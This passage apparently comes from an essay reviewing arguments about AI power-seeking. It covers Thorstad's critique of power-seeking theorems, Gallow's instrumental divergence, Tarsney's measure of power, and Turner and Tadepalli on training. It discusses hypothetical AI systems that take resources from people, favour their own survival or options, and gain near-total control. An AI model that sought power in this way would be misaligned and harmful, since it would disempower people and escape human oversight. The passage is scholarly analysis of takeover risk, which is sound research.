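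He also doubts that rearranging an agent's values tells us much about the agent. Suppose a person would rather help an old lady across the road than rob, blackmail or murder her. Most rearrangements of those values would put a crime first, but few of them were ever likely to come about, so the person's decency isn't luck. Turner and colleagues partly agree. They write that designers usually try to specify a good reward, which makes some arrangements likelier than others, but that it may still be hard to find a reward that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking.

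Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) applies the same criticism to an older result by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares that is directly about taking resources. In their simplest example, the universe consists of regions filled with bits. An agent can ruin a charged bit to gain one unit of energy, then use that unit to charge an empty bit somewhere else. Each region has a weight, and the agent maximizes the weighted number of charged bits. Suppose the region where people live has weight 1 and another has weight 2. Ruining a charged bit in the human region lowers the total by 1, and using the energy to charge a bit in the other region raises it by 2, so the agent keeps taking energy from the human region as long as the other region has empty bits.

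Thorstad replies that the designers presumably set the weights. If they give the human region weight 3, resources flow into it instead. He accepts that an agent with no concern for people wouldn't treat them well, but finds this unsurprising, since he has no concern for coffee beans and grinds them every morning. The result therefore doesn't show how likely designers are to get the weights wrong.

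Most people would find more money useful, but few would rob a bank for it and even fewer would try to rule the world. Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe needs AI systems to resemble the people who would try to rule the world, whereas the theorems support something closer to the claim that AI systems would find power useful. He doesn't deny that AI systems might sometimes try to keep their options open. His argument is a strong objection to treating the theorems as proof of disaster, but it is less reassuring to anyone who thinks training could produce systems with few competing values.

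In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random and asks what would follow. In a one-off decision between two options, the AI is equally likely to prefer either. But Gallow finds three biases: towards acts that leave less to chance, towards choices that allow more choices later, and, in many decisions, towards keeping its present desires.

This last bias is the one that favours the hub. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent sees a new prize each day and must either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. With five prizes, each equally likely to be the agent's favourite, the chance that it waits on the first day is four in five.

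But an agent that prefers more choices doesn't necessarily prefer survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can either stop safely or play Russian roulette, with the same offer after every round it survives. Playing leads to more possible choices, so a random agent is more likely to play than to stop, even though an agent that plays ten rounds has only about a 16% chance of surviving them. Killing off humanity might also leave an AI with fewer choices, because other agents force decisions on it. Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is "mostly false" but contains grains of truth that might still give us reason to worry.

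Tarsney is more sympathetic to the thesis. He defines power as the range of probabilities an agent can bring about. If one situation offers every option another does, plus others, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If it extends the range in every direction, the agent is virtually certain to choose it and would accept at least a small risk to get it. Money and computing time might come close to doing this, because they help with so many things.

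But most real choices involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank the options in all of them and still predict what a random agent will do. Suppose again that there are four outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome is certain to avoid it with the first option but has a 1/6 chance of getting it with the second. An agent that wants only one outcome has a 1/3 chance of getting it with the first option and a 1/2 chance with the second. Which option gives more power therefore depends on what the agent wants.

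This problem largely disappears when an agent has a good chance of near-total control, because the ability to bring about almost anything is useful for almost any goal. Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to predict more about an AI that could realistically take over the world than about one surrounded by powerful rivals. The hyper-parasites in Tierra never came near total control, nor did any barnacle or fungus, so evolved products are a poor test of the thesis in the situations where it should predict most. Tarsney also says that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent AI would be more than enough reason to worry.

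### From evolved products to plans

When Tierra's memory is full, a program can spread only by using memory that another program would have used, but a plan can give someone power without taking it from anyone else. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering pizza who would each accept any topping another suggested. Each has complete power over the order without reducing anyone else's. People compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would often accumulate resources at others' expense, but admit that nobody yet formally understands when seeking power means disempowering someone else.

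Bensinger reintroduces conflict by assuming a goal so ambitious that people are either in the way or made of material it could use. That may be reasonable for the largest goals, but it gives us little reason to expect conflict from a plan that needs only an afternoon of computing time and a few chemicals, which a laboratory could buy.

Search may also produce a system that wants power. Turner and Tadepalli explicitly speculate that a highly capable trained system might pursue goals of its own, and that training it with different rewards would give it different goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would presumably change their priorities. They also cite Turner's earlier argument that a trained system needn't adopt its reward as a goal.

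Natural selection produced human beings, who have goals and make plans to achieve them. If training does the same in AI, then results about agents with random goals are relevant to AI, however the agents arose. This would be a different argument from the one based on Tierra, whose parasites took resources without wanting them. People who are worried about AI can use both arguments, but the parasites aren't evidence that AI systems will make plans to gain power.

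The strength of the search also matters. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. An early learning algorithm, DQN, never got out of the first room, so no choice of rewards could have sent it elsewhere. Suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms, and that the first room contains a key while the others contain a sword. The trained player may stay in the first room if the key is worth more, but it leaves to get the sword if we swap the two values. Go-Explore, a much stronger algorithm, can probably find many more combinations of objects, so its behaviour should depend even more on the options outside the first room.

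They expect better algorithms to be generally easier to redirect, and so to tend more strongly towards power. If so, the modest record of early genetic algorithms is weak evidence about the searches people worry about now.

Even a very strong search can't find options that don't exist. A search for programs that can open accounts, hire people or rent computers has many more options to find than a search for simulated creatures that walk. Bensinger's argument is about goals that would require both a very strong search and access to options like those programs have. None of the evolved circuits, creatures or parasites came from a search with both that strength and that access.
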